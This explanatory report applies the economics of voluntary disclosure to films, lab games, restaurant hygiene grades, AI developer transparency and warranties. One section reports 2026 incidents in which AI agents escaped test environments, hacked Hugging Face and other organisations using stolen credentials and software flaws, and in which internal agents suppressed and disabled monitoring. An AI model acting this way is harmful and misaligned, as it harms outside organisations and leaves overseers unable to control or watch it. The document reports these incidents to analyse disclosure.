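The draft also estimates how many steps of strategic reasoning moviegoers take. On a quality scale from 0 to 100, someone who ignores the missing reviews rates a film at 50. Someone who realises that studios hide below-average films rates it at 25, and someone who realises that studios expect this reaction rates it at 12.5. Full unraveling requires moviegoers to repeat this reasoning until the rating falls to 0. The estimate is only one or two steps, about as many as people take in laboratory games.

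The main weakness of this evidence is that studios chose which films to withhold from critics. They may have withheld films whose fans ignore critics, such as the fourth film in a horror series. If those films earn more than others of equal quality, cold openings will appear profitable even if they have no effect. Brown and colleagues accept that selection may play a role. The lack of any gain on DVD counts against this explanation, since horror fans buy DVDs too, but evidence from films withheld at random would be much stronger.

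Studios also seemed to overlook the profit from opening films cold. In the smaller sample, only 7% of films opened that way, although many mediocre films would apparently have earned more if they had. In the draft's interpretation, studios overestimate how sophisticated moviegoers are. If so, some sellers disclose because they wrongly expect buyers to punish silence.

### Silence in the laboratory

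In a laboratory, experimenters know the true quality and can remove costs, rivals and differences in taste. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) uses a game with a sender and a receiver. The sender learns a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the truth, while the sender earns more the higher the guess is. If everyone reasons as the theory assumes, only senders with a 1 ever stay silent, and receivers always guess 1 when they hear nothing.

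Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Senders can gain from silence even when receivers are not far wrong. Suppose receivers guess 2.2 on average when a sender is silent. A sender with a 2 then gains slightly from silence, while a sender with a 3 still reports. If 1 and 2 are equally likely, silent senders' numbers average 1.5, so receivers overestimate them by 0.7.

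Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected others to do. Senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more, so they were mostly responding sensibly to receivers who overestimated their numbers. Receivers' guesses also matched their own stated beliefs, which suggests that many really did think silent senders had higher numbers than they had, and weren't just entering guesses carelessly.

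Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Feedback helped because a receiver who repeatedly guesses 2 and learns that the answer was 1 soon has reason to guess lower. A filmgoer learns the same evening whether an unreviewed film was bad, but the next unreviewed film may be a year away. A patient may need many years to learn whether an HMO that didn't disclose its quality was bad. The buyer of a credence good may never learn its quality, so experience won't teach that buyer to distrust silence.

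Sellers can also fail to reason far enough. In the earlier example with evenly spread quality and a disclosure cost of 10, every seller above 20 ends up disclosing. If nobody discloses, a silent seller receives 50, so only sellers above 60 gain by proving their quality. Once they disclose, silence is worth 30 and sellers above 40 gain. After that, silence is worth 20 and the threshold falls to 30. A seller of quality 35 should therefore disclose, but it will stay silent if it thinks just one step ahead and expects only the first round of better sellers to disclose.

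Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning*, tested this explanation by making the reasoning easier. In their baseline game, all senders decided at the same time and had to work out what the others would do. In another version, senders decided essentially in sequence, so they could see better types disclose before responding. The experimenters also varied the cost of disclosure. A lower cost shortens the chain of reasoning. At a cost of 1, the thresholds in the example are 51, 26.5 and so on, so the seller of quality 35 has to anticipate only one round.

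Both changes increased disclosure, and almost everyone disclosed in the treatment that combined them. Benndorf and colleagues calibrated a model in which players reason only a limited number of steps, and it fitted the disclosure rates across treatments well. These results suggest that unraveling can work when disclosure is cheap and sellers can see one another disclose. They are consistent with the experiment with the secret numbers, because a market can contain both sellers who reason too little and buyers who trust too much.

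### When the best sellers stay silent

In the cases so far, silent sellers were on the whole worse than those who disclosed. Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, are a partial exception. In 2011 the county began grading their hygiene from A to D and let them choose whether to have their grades posted online. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) examined inspections from 2007 to 2013 and found that only 58% of inspections under the new system led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often. But among those that earned an A, the cleanest were less likely to post it than those that barely qualified.

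Harbaugh and To (2018), in *False Modesty*, explain how this can happen even when disclosure is free. In their model, unlike in the standard theory, buyers have some information of their own, such as a friend's recommendation, and the seller can prove that its quality meets a standard, but not its exact quality.

Suppose quality is evenly spread from 0 to 100 and any seller of quality 40 or more can show a certificate. Each buyer also hears one opinion, and the chance that it is favourable equals the seller's quality, so a seller of quality 90 gets a good word 90% of the time. If nobody ever shows the certificate, buyers value a seller at 67 after a good opinion and at 33 after a bad one. A silent seller of quality $q$ then receives on average

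$$\frac{q}{100}\cdot\frac{200}{3} + \left(1-\frac{q}{100}\right)\cdot\frac{100}{3} = \frac{100+q}{3},$$

which is about 47 at quality 40 and 63 at quality 90.

Now suppose that if a seller shows the certificate, buyers conclude that the seller barely passed and pay 40. Every qualified seller then does better by staying silent, so nobody shows the certificate. The buyers' suspicion is reasonable because the seller most likely to show it is the one who would lose least by doing so. A seller of quality 40 would lose only about 7, compared with about 23 for a seller of quality 90.

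This works only if the standard is easy to meet. Even the most suspicious buyers will pay $s$ to a seller who just meets a standard of $s$ and shows the certificate. Staying silent earns that seller $(100+s)/3$, which is less than $s$ when the standard is above 50. Harbaugh and To find that disclosure is also certain if buyers initially expect little of sellers, or if the grades are fine enough. Fine grades bring the model close to the one in which sellers can prove their exact quality and the best sellers never gain by hiding it.

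Full disclosure is possible even when the standard is easy to meet. If buyers expect every qualified seller to show the certificate, they read silence as failure, so all qualified sellers show it. Another possible outcome is that middling sellers disclose to avoid being mistaken for bad ones, while the best stay silent and rely on what buyers have heard about them. Economists call this silence countersignaling. When it occurs, requiring everyone to disclose can help good sellers, because showing a certificate no longer makes them look anxious.

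Harbaugh and To illustrate the idea with academic titles. They collected voicemail greetings and course syllabi from full-time faculty with PhDs in 26 economics departments in one American state. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 greetings included a title such as "Dr" or "Professor", compared with 33 of 121 at other universities. The difference was larger on syllabi, at 1 of 124 compared with 29 of 70. Titles cost nothing to use and were accurate, so neither cost nor lack of proof explains the difference. Local custom might explain it, since colleagues copy one another and students at a research university may already assume that their lecturers have doctorates.

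A similar doubt applies to the restaurant data. If diners already assume that a highly regarded restaurant is clean, posting an A gains it nothing and the owner may not bother. That would produce the same pattern even if no one thought less of a restaurant for posting an A. Bederson and colleagues favour countersignaling after considering other explanations, but the most direct test would be to show diners the same restaurant with and without its grade.

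In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng propose a different reason for silence at both extremes. A politician may not know whether voters want to see a high income, which suggests success, or a low one, which would excuse a small tax bill. Publishing an extreme figure is risky, so a cautious politician keeps quiet, while one with a middling income risks less by disclosing. Bond and Zeng cite the restaurant data in support, along with a 2015 study by Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. But the explanation depends on the seller not knowing what the audience prefers, and diners presumably prefer a clean kitchen, so it seems to fit tax returns better than restaurant hygiene.

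### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene in 1998. Some of its cities made restaurants display the grade card, and others left the choice to the owner. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie used this difference to compare compulsory and voluntary disclosure in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). According to Jin's later summary, hygiene improved substantially under both rules, and the difference between them was statistically detectable but too small to matter much in practice.

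This is some of the best evidence in favour of unraveling. Owners who could hide a bad grade cleaned their kitchens almost as much as owners who had to post it, as though they expected customers to notice a missing card. But conditions were unusually favourable to unraveling. Every restaurant received a grade, displaying the card cost nothing, and customers could see the cards in neighbouring windows. A diner who passed four A's and then an empty window needed only one step of reasoning to suspect a bad grade.

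Jin and Leslie also reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% after grading began, compared with the rest of California. That figure became a standard argument for compulsory disclosure. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the finding with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors must report by law, and concluded that the evidence did not support it.

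The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history struck Southern California before Los Angeles began grading, so illness there was unusually high at the start of the comparison and would have fallen anyway. Ho and his co-authors found the same drop in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. The drop in Los Angeles is therefore poor evidence that the grades reduced illness.

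Their criticism concerns illness and leaves open whether restaurants became cleaner. The evidence that they did comes mainly from inspection scores, and inspectors may score more generously once a single point can decide whether a restaurant displays an A or a B. Hospital admissions had seemed to settle that doubt because inspectors don't determine them. Without that evidence, it is much less certain that grading made anyone safer.

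### Which assumption fails most often

The assumption that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence has the most evidence against it. The laboratory evidence is strong, because the experimenters knew what silent senders were hiding and asked receivers what they believed. The evidence from real purchases is weaker, because only the film study measures how buyers with their own money at stake respond to a silent seller, and the studios in that study chose which films to withhold.

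Naive buyers cannot account for all the silence, though. If proof were free and quality evenly spread, sellers of above-average quality would always gain by proving it, so only the bottom half would stay silent even if every buyer were naive. About 70% of HMOs declined to release their statistics, so on these assumptions something else must also have kept some of them quiet. Plausible reasons are cost, a wish to avoid direct competition and fear of attracting sick patients, but the available data do not show how much each contributed.

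## What do AI developers reveal about their systems, and what do they leave out?

AI developers publish a lot about their models, but much less of what an outsider would need to check what they say. Their main document is the system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California law require developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models trained with very large amounts of computation. Developers decide for themselves whether to disclose most other information, so their choices are a test of unraveling.

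### What developers report and omit

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose 100 items of information. The items cover what went into a developer's main model, the model itself, and its use after release. Developers generally published the results of many tests of capability and risk, but they often said little about how they ran the tests and rarely gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release.

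No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This matters because a model can reproduce answers from its training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 200 of a test's 1,000 questions and can answer 70% of the rest. It will score 76% on the test, but a buyer will find that it answers only 70% of new questions correctly.

Developers disclosed least about training data, the computation used in training, and how people use the models after release. The project website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), adds that six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, including basics such as its size and architecture. A buyer can do without some of these facts, since a model's size does not determine how well it sorts invoices. Buyers have more need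 for information about use after release, when rare failures show up.

Some developers let anyone download their trained models. These open-weight models usually come with a model card, which is similar to a system card but often much shorter. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Nearly all had a card, and 75% had some content specific to safety. But the safety sections often relied on general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, without describing the tests or the failures observed. Such warnings are true of every model, so buyers can't use them to tell a safer model from a riskier one.

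### Is disclosure declining?

The average score on the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. This drop overstates the decline in disclosure, because the researchers changed the list of items in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

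Part of the decline seems real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Companies also cooperated less with the researchers. According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of those it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

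As Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out, the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. It can't show whether the silent developers have worse models, as unraveling would predict. It does show that the pressure to disclose is uneven. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, unraveling began and then stopped, as it did with salad dressing.

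IBM, which scored 95, and the next two highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. The four companies that do so earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine for what they disclosed about the inputs to their models. Business customers may ask harder questions than consumers do, and may be more willing to go elsewhere if they get no answer. But with only four such companies, it is hard to separate the effect of their customers from the effect of everything else they have in common.

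An evaluator can also treat silence as a bad sign. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers partly on the information they provide. In its July 2026 ranking of nine companies, none earned an A in any category. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, had not answered the institute's survey, and neither had Alibaba, xAI or DeepSeek. Mistral replied that the grading did not suit its approach of releasing models that users can download and modify. This objection is a reason to doubt the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey.

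### Vendors who answer a standard form

Most public agencies buy AI from vendors, many of which build their products on another company's model. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, wrote a form called the AI FactSheet for these vendors to complete. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as training data, performance and the conditions in which the product works badly. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026).

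A standard form should help unraveling, because it makes a missing answer easy to see. Yet vendors reported no performance results on 21 of the 39 forms. On 18 of those, they mentioned a measure of performance but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number that nobody could check, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. None of the reported results came from a publicly available set of test cases.

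Vendors were no better at describing their training data, and 22 forms contained little or no information about it. One vendor wrote that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images" but did not describe them. Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 forms received the top mark for this.

Kuehnert and colleagues found that many vendors treated the form as an advertisement. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so a form may be the first thing a customer sees. When asked about performance, one vendor reported a 70 to 90% reduction in the time it takes to write a report. A buyer would also want to know how many errors the reports contain.

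The buyers did little to discourage this. The coalition mainly checked whether forms were complete, not whether the answers were accurate or informative. One official said they didn't want technical explanations and only wanted to know how the product would solve the problem. Others wanted details about training data and risk, but both sides acknowledged that an agency might lack the expertise to interpret them. A vendor that publishes careful test results may therefore gain little over one that claims "high accuracy".

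An agency can still follow up a vague answer with a more specific question. Trust may help too, as one agency employee said that a vendor had done its best with the form because it knew the agency wasn't trying to catch it out. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. But when a vendor answers one city privately, the next city has to ask again.

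### Twenty-seven private versions and one public score

Developers can also pick the best of many results, as the seller in the earlier example did with ten tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. Some developers could test several versions privately and choose which scores to make public. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released its Llama 4 models.

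To see how much luck alone could add, suppose that all 27 versions are equally good and that their ratings differ only through chance, following a bell curve. A single rating has a 97.72% chance of being less than two standard deviations above the true value. The chance that all 27 are below that level is

$$0.9772^{27} \approx 0.54.$$

So there is almost a 50% chance that the best rating is at least two standard deviations too high, and on average it is too high by about two standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 rating points, the developer gains about 20 points. On the site's scale, a 20-point lead implies winning about 53% of votes, even though the other model is equally good. That is a small advantage in use, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

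Real versions differ in quality, so part of the best one's lead may be genuine. The effect of luck also fades if the site collects many new votes after release. But any advantage from choosing the version whose style pleases voters most will remain, and that version may not give the most accurate answers. Unless readers know about the 27 attempts and allow for the luck, an equally good model from a rival that submitted only one will look worse.

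### What buyers do with better information

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built an artificial market for AI systems to see how people use information about quality. Each of 330 participants judged 30 cases: whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. For each case they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for each right answer. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

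Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw a label giving each system's test accuracy, but a third of the bad systems had labeled accuracy as high as that of the good ones. A final group, which faced nine bad systems, also saw the quality of the data behind each system, and this was enough to identify the good one with certainty.

Good systems were right 90% of the time, but the paper gives conflicting accuracy figures for bad ones. In one place they are right 15% of the time and in another they are wrong 15% of the time, while the labels show accuracy of about 65% or 90%. The payoffs are based on bad systems being right 15% of the time, and the results fit this. Participants who faced nine bad systems without information got only about 43% of cases right. If bad systems had been right 85% of the time, they would have got over 60% right.

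Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people deciding alone would be right about 55% of the time.

| Bad systems out of ten | System chosen at random | System with a high accuracy label | System known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Delegating is therefore worthwhile with three bad systems even without information, with six only if there are labels, and with nine only under full disclosure. The paper's payoff table differs slightly from this arithmetic in most cells, but it shows delegating to be worthwhile in the same cases.

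Participants delegated less when more systems were bad, but they did not adjust nearly enough. Outside the fully informed group, they delegated about 60% of cases when three systems were bad and a third of cases when nine were. Labels did not change how often people delegated, but did help them choose between systems. Participants with labels got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. There was no clear gain when nine were bad, since three in four of the systems with high labels were bad.

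Even fully informed participants delegated only 57.7% of their cases, although they could have delegated every one to a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them about 18% of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as possible reasons, but the experiment did not distinguish between them.

Despite this under-use, the maker of a good system in this market would still gain a great deal from proving its quality. When nine systems were bad and participants had no information, the one good system would have received about 3% of decisions. Full disclosure raised its share to almost 58%.

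The experiment shows that people can use even an imperfect label to avoid bad products. But it had no real sellers, and nobody in it chose to withhold a label, so it does not show whether people would distrust a developer that did. Participants also did not have to read a long system card, where the useful number may be hard to find.

### When AI agents reached outside systems

Buyers can notice that a test result is missing, but they usually have no reason to suspect that an incident report is missing, because most companies have nothing to report on most days. In 2026 several AI developers had incidents to report involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by running programs or using websites.

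The best-documented case is OpenAI's. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

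The victim told the public first, but OpenAI spoke only a day after making the connection. What OpenAI should have known earlier is in dispute. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. If OpenAI missed them, it had nothing to disclose only because it had not been watching closely enough.

OpenAI's models had also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to the state's complaint. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes this as one of a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

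Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The company disclosed the breaches a day before the press covered them, but more than three months after the first of these tests. The delay alone doesn't show whether Anthropic had been hiding the breaches or had only just found them. ITPro has linked incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at Irregular, a firm that tests AI models. That link would make late discovery at several companies more plausible.

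The companies made their admissions after a victim had spoken publicly, and this timing fits the theory in which a company may not know its own bad news. Before July, buyers had little reason to suspect that agents were escaping from tests, so a company lost nothing by staying silent. Once one case was public, buyers could ask every other developer whether the same had happened there. The attack may also have led companies to search their own records for the first time.

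### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems. He also says its conduct is a public nuisance, the legal term for something that harms or endangers a community. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI had investigated it openly.

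Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI itself had told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

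The suit's claims about misleading statements matter for unraveling, which needs a penalty for lying. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 occasions as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, far too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and those could be much larger.

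### Bad news that developers volunteered

Developers sometimes publish facts that seem to count against them. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own system for classifying dangerous capabilities. It had never given a model that rating before. In April, Anthropic had released its model Mythos only to a small number of trusted organisations, because the model could expose security weaknesses to attackers. Restrictions of this kind cost a company sales, so they are more convincing than a statement.

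Still, a Critical rating may not be bad news to a buyer. A model that can break into well-defended systems is also unusually good at finding their flaws, and security firms will pay for that. The rating is bad news mainly for people whose systems someone might attack with the model. Unraveling depends on everyone ranking products the same way, but a Critical rating can attract customers while alarming everyone else.

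OpenAI's disclosures about its own controls are stronger evidence of candour. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. Neither finding makes its products look better, and both later appeared in Bonta's complaint.

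In November OpenAI also announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. ITPro reads this as a response to political pressure, and OpenAI linked the plan to commitments it had made under an agreement with the White House. Disclosure under pressure can be just as informative as voluntary disclosure, but it is weaker evidence that the market rewards openness.

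### Why developers stay silent

Developers leave out some information to protect trade secrets. A vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that it would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Other vendors feared that if they gave information to an agency, competitors could obtain it through public-records laws. A detailed account of training data could also help a rival build a similar model. But developers also don't adequately disclose the percentage of test questions that appeared in the training data, even though a rival would learn very little from it.

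The risk of lawsuits is another plausible reason developers stay silent about training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, as Wan and colleagues mention, and a developer that lists its largest sources may be giving evidence to the next claimant. Legal risk also discourages companies from reporting incidents, because others can sue them over the conduct they disclose. OpenAI's report on disabled monitoring appeared in a court filing within about six weeks.

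The risk of misuse justifies withholding some details from the public, such as the exact prompts that get past a model's safeguards, but not from a trusted examiner. It does not justify withholding how much energy or water a company used in training.

Some sellers leave information out because they don't have it. Vendors that build on another company's model told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not describe its training data to a city that asked, because they could not see the data. Developers may also not have measured everything the index covers. As in Dye's model, a seller can then hide a bad result, because buyers can't distinguish that seller from one that has no result.

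The remaining explanation is that buyers do not penalise developers for silence. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often people downloaded an open-weight model and how much its card said about risks and rules of use; downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. This is weak evidence on its own, because they counted keywords, which measure length better than quality, and looked only at models that were already popular. People who download a free model may also test it themselves instead of reading the card.

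The FactSheets support the same conclusion, because the agencies had asked about performance and more than half of the vendors in the sample still gave no results. So does the gap between companies that sell to businesses and those that sell to consumers, if business customers insist on answers. None of this evidence measures the sales a developer loses by staying silent, as the film study did for studios. But secrecy, lawsuits and misuse mostly explain why developers withhold facts that would do harm if revealed. They don't explain why so few developers publish the methods behind ordinary accuracy tests, which would do little harm and would help the best developers prove that their scores are real.

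## When does a warranty make up for hidden quality, and can an AI system carry one?

A seller that cannot prove its product rarely fails can still promise to pay when it does. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that buyers can learn a product's quality from its warranty, because a generous warranty costs the maker less if the product is reliable. Grossman, in the paper with the box of apples, later argued that buyers with a full warranty do not need to know the quality, because they lose nothing if it is low.

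### When buyers no longer need to know the quality

Suppose buyers can't tell good versions of a product from bad ones. The product is worth 100 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it fails. Good versions fail 2% of the time and bad ones 20%, so a good one is worth 98 on average and a bad one 80. Both cost 85 to make, so a bad one is worth less than it costs.

Without a warranty, buyers pay for average quality. If half the products are good, the price is 89 and both kinds of seller make a profit of 4. If fewer than about 28% are good, the average value is below 85 and nobody can sell at a profit. Now suppose sellers charge 100 and refund 100 if the product fails.

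| | Good product | Bad product |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 100 |
| Average refund | 2 | 20 |
| Left after refunds | 98 | 80 |
| Production cost | 85 | 85 |
| Profit | 13 | −5 |

The bad seller leaves the market because it now has to pay when its products fail. The buyer gets either a working product or his money back, so he has no reason to ask about the failure rate.

The production cost drives the bad seller out. In Grossman's basic model the products already exist, so a bad seller saves nothing by leaving. It offers the same full warranty as a good seller and keeps 80, so the buyer can't tell from the contract which type of seller is offering it.

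A full warranty does not always favour the more reliable product either. According to Wehrt's *Warranties* (1998), the firm with the lowest total of production cost and expected compensation wins in competition. If the bad product cost only 60 to make, its total would be 80, compared with 87 for the good one, and buyers would get the bad one, with a full refund if it failed. That would also be the better use of resources, provided that a refund makes up for a failure.

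A monopolist with a bad product might try charging 90 and offering a smaller refund of 40. Buyers who think the product is equally likely to be good or bad would value this offer at 93.40 and accept it. But a good seller would not make the offer, since it would keep only 89.20 after refunds instead of 98. A bad seller would gain from it, keeping 82 instead of 80. Buyers should therefore conclude that the product is bad and the offer is worth only 88 to them, and refuse to pay 90.

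The same reasoning that made silence suspicious in the box of apples applies here to a contract. Grossman also assumes that buyers dislike risk, while a seller of many units can predict its refunds almost exactly. A full warranty is then also valuable as insurance, and a seller that withholds it gives up money buyers would have paid for that protection.

### When buyers learn the quality from the warranty

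In Spence's theory, a warranty can reveal quality without covering the whole loss. Suppose buyers believe that only good products come with a refund of 75. They will pay 99.50 for one, which is 98 for the product and 1.50 for the chance of a refund. The good seller pays out 1.50 on average and makes 13. A bad seller that copied the offer would pay out 15 on average and lose 0.50, so bad sellers don't offer the refund, and the buyers' belief is correct.

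A refund of 50 would be too small. Buyers who took it as proof of quality would pay 99, so a bad seller could copy the offer, pay out 10 on average and still make 4. The warranty has to be generous enough that only a reliable seller can afford to offer it.

Grossman points out that buyers in Spence's model need to know how warranties and quality are related in the market. Car buyers might know this from years of experience, but buyers of a new product with only one maker can't, so Grossman based his argument on what a buyer can work out from a single offer.

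Both arguments can fail if buyers underestimate how often products break. Spence showed that in a competitive market, such buyers will not buy warranties at all if they don't mind risk, because they think the protection is worth less than it costs. Wehrt adds that they may also choose the wrong product. Suppose they think failures are a third as common as they are, and the bad product costs 75 to make and sells for that price without a warranty. It seems to them to be worth about 93, a gain of 18, while the good product seems to offer a gain of at most about 14. They buy the bad one and gain 5, when the good one would have given them 13.

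### Why sellers offer less than full cover

Grossman was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more. People can buy health insurance, but not usually from their doctor, and theft insurance, but not from the company that sold them the burglar alarm. Product warranties are also shorter than the theory suggests. Wehrt noted in 1998 that many ran for one year on goods that lasted more than ten.

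One reason is that buyers take less care of a product when someone else pays for its failure, an example of moral hazard. Wehrt explains a 1985 model by Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross in which the seller and the buyer can both make failure less likely, but neither can see what the other does. Suppose a failure costs the buyer 100 and the warranty refunds 60. A precaution that cuts the risk of failure by one percentage point saves 1 on average, of which the seller gains 0.60 and the buyer 0.40. A seller would therefore take such a precaution if it cost 0.50, but a buyer would not. Raising the refund makes the seller more careful and the buyer less so. The best contract the two can agree on is usually a partial warranty, which leaves both somewhat careless.

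Many warranties have terms that guard against this problem. Wehrt reports that they often exclude commercial use, rough treatment and missed maintenance, and lapse if the owner tries to open the product. Parts deep inside, which the owner can't easily damage, often have longer cover. Lutz (1989), in *Warranties as Signals Under Consumer Moral Hazard*, studied how owners' carelessness affects what buyers can infer from a warranty. Tan (1988), in *Monopoly Provision of Product Warranties*, found that where the owner's care matters more than the maker's work, products with more generous warranties can break down more often, even though they are better made.

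A court may also be unable to tell who caused a failure. An engine can seize because the factory fitted it badly or because the driver never changed the oil. If the court can't tell which happened, it can't enforce a contract that makes the seller pay only for its own mistakes. Grossman's model avoids this problem by assuming that buyers can't affect the chance of failure.

The seller must also have enough money to pay claims when they arrive. Suppose a bad seller makes 1,000 units for 85,000, sells them with a full warranty for 100,000 and will owe about 20,000 in refunds. If its owners take out the remaining 15,000 and close the firm before the products fail, they make a profit and the buyers get no refunds. A full warranty from such a seller doesn't distinguish it from a good seller.

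An insurer can back a seller's warranty, but the warranty makes up for hidden quality only if the insurer charges bad sellers more. If half the sellers are good and the insurer can't tell which, it must charge everyone 11 to cover its average payout. Good and bad sellers then each make a profit of 4, the same as without a warranty. Grossman saw that third-party insurance would work as well as a seller's own warranty if the insurer knew each seller's quality and priced accordingly, but he thought this was rare.

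A warranty is harder to honor when every unit can fail at once. Grossman assumes that a firm selling many units can predict its refunds by the law of large numbers. If a firm sells 10,000 good products, each with an independent 2% chance of failure, it can expect about 200 failures and will almost never see more than 250. It will owe about 20,000 in refunds, well within the 150,000 it has left after paying for production. If there is instead a 2% chance that a shared flaw makes all 10,000 fail together, the average payout is the same, but the firm will usually owe nothing and occasionally owe a million, far more than it has.

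Wehrt distinguishes manufacturing flaws, which affect some units, from design flaws, which affect all of them. A seller that knows of a design flaw will not offer a warranty, and one that doesn't know may offer a warranty it can't afford. He suggests this is why research on warranties concentrates on manufacturing flaws. Copies of an AI model are identical, so its flaws are closer to design flaws.

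### Do longer warranties mean better products?

The evidence that warranties signal quality is weak. Tan cites several studies from the early 1980s that found only a weak, and not always positive, relationship between quality and warranty cover or price. Wiener (1985), in *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?*, did find that products with better warranties tended to be more reliable. Lázár (2014), in *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties*, describes later work by Junhong Chu and Pradeep Chintagunta on American computer servers and cars. They found evidence that warranties serve as insurance and let sellers charge different customers different prices, but no evidence that warranties signal quality or encourage firms to improve it.

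Buyers may nevertheless take a warranty as a sign of quality. Lázár reports that Choi and Ishii studied American car buyers in 2010 and found that a longer engine and transmission warranty mattered more to them as a signal of quality than as insurance. Makers with weaker reputations have a reason to exploit this by offering longer warranties. At the time, Hyundai covered these parts for two years longer than Honda did on comparable cars.

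Less reliable products might have longer warranties for several reasons. Tan's explanation is that owners become careless. Balachander (2001) showed that it can also happen when a newcomer competes with an established product whose reliability buyers already know, because the newcomer has more need to signal its own. Demand may contribute too, since Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine (2016), in *Service Competition and Product Quality in the U.S. Automobile Industry*, found that a longer warranty attracts more buyers when a car's quality is lower. Warranties therefore mattered more to American makers than to foreign ones, whose cars were better during the study period.

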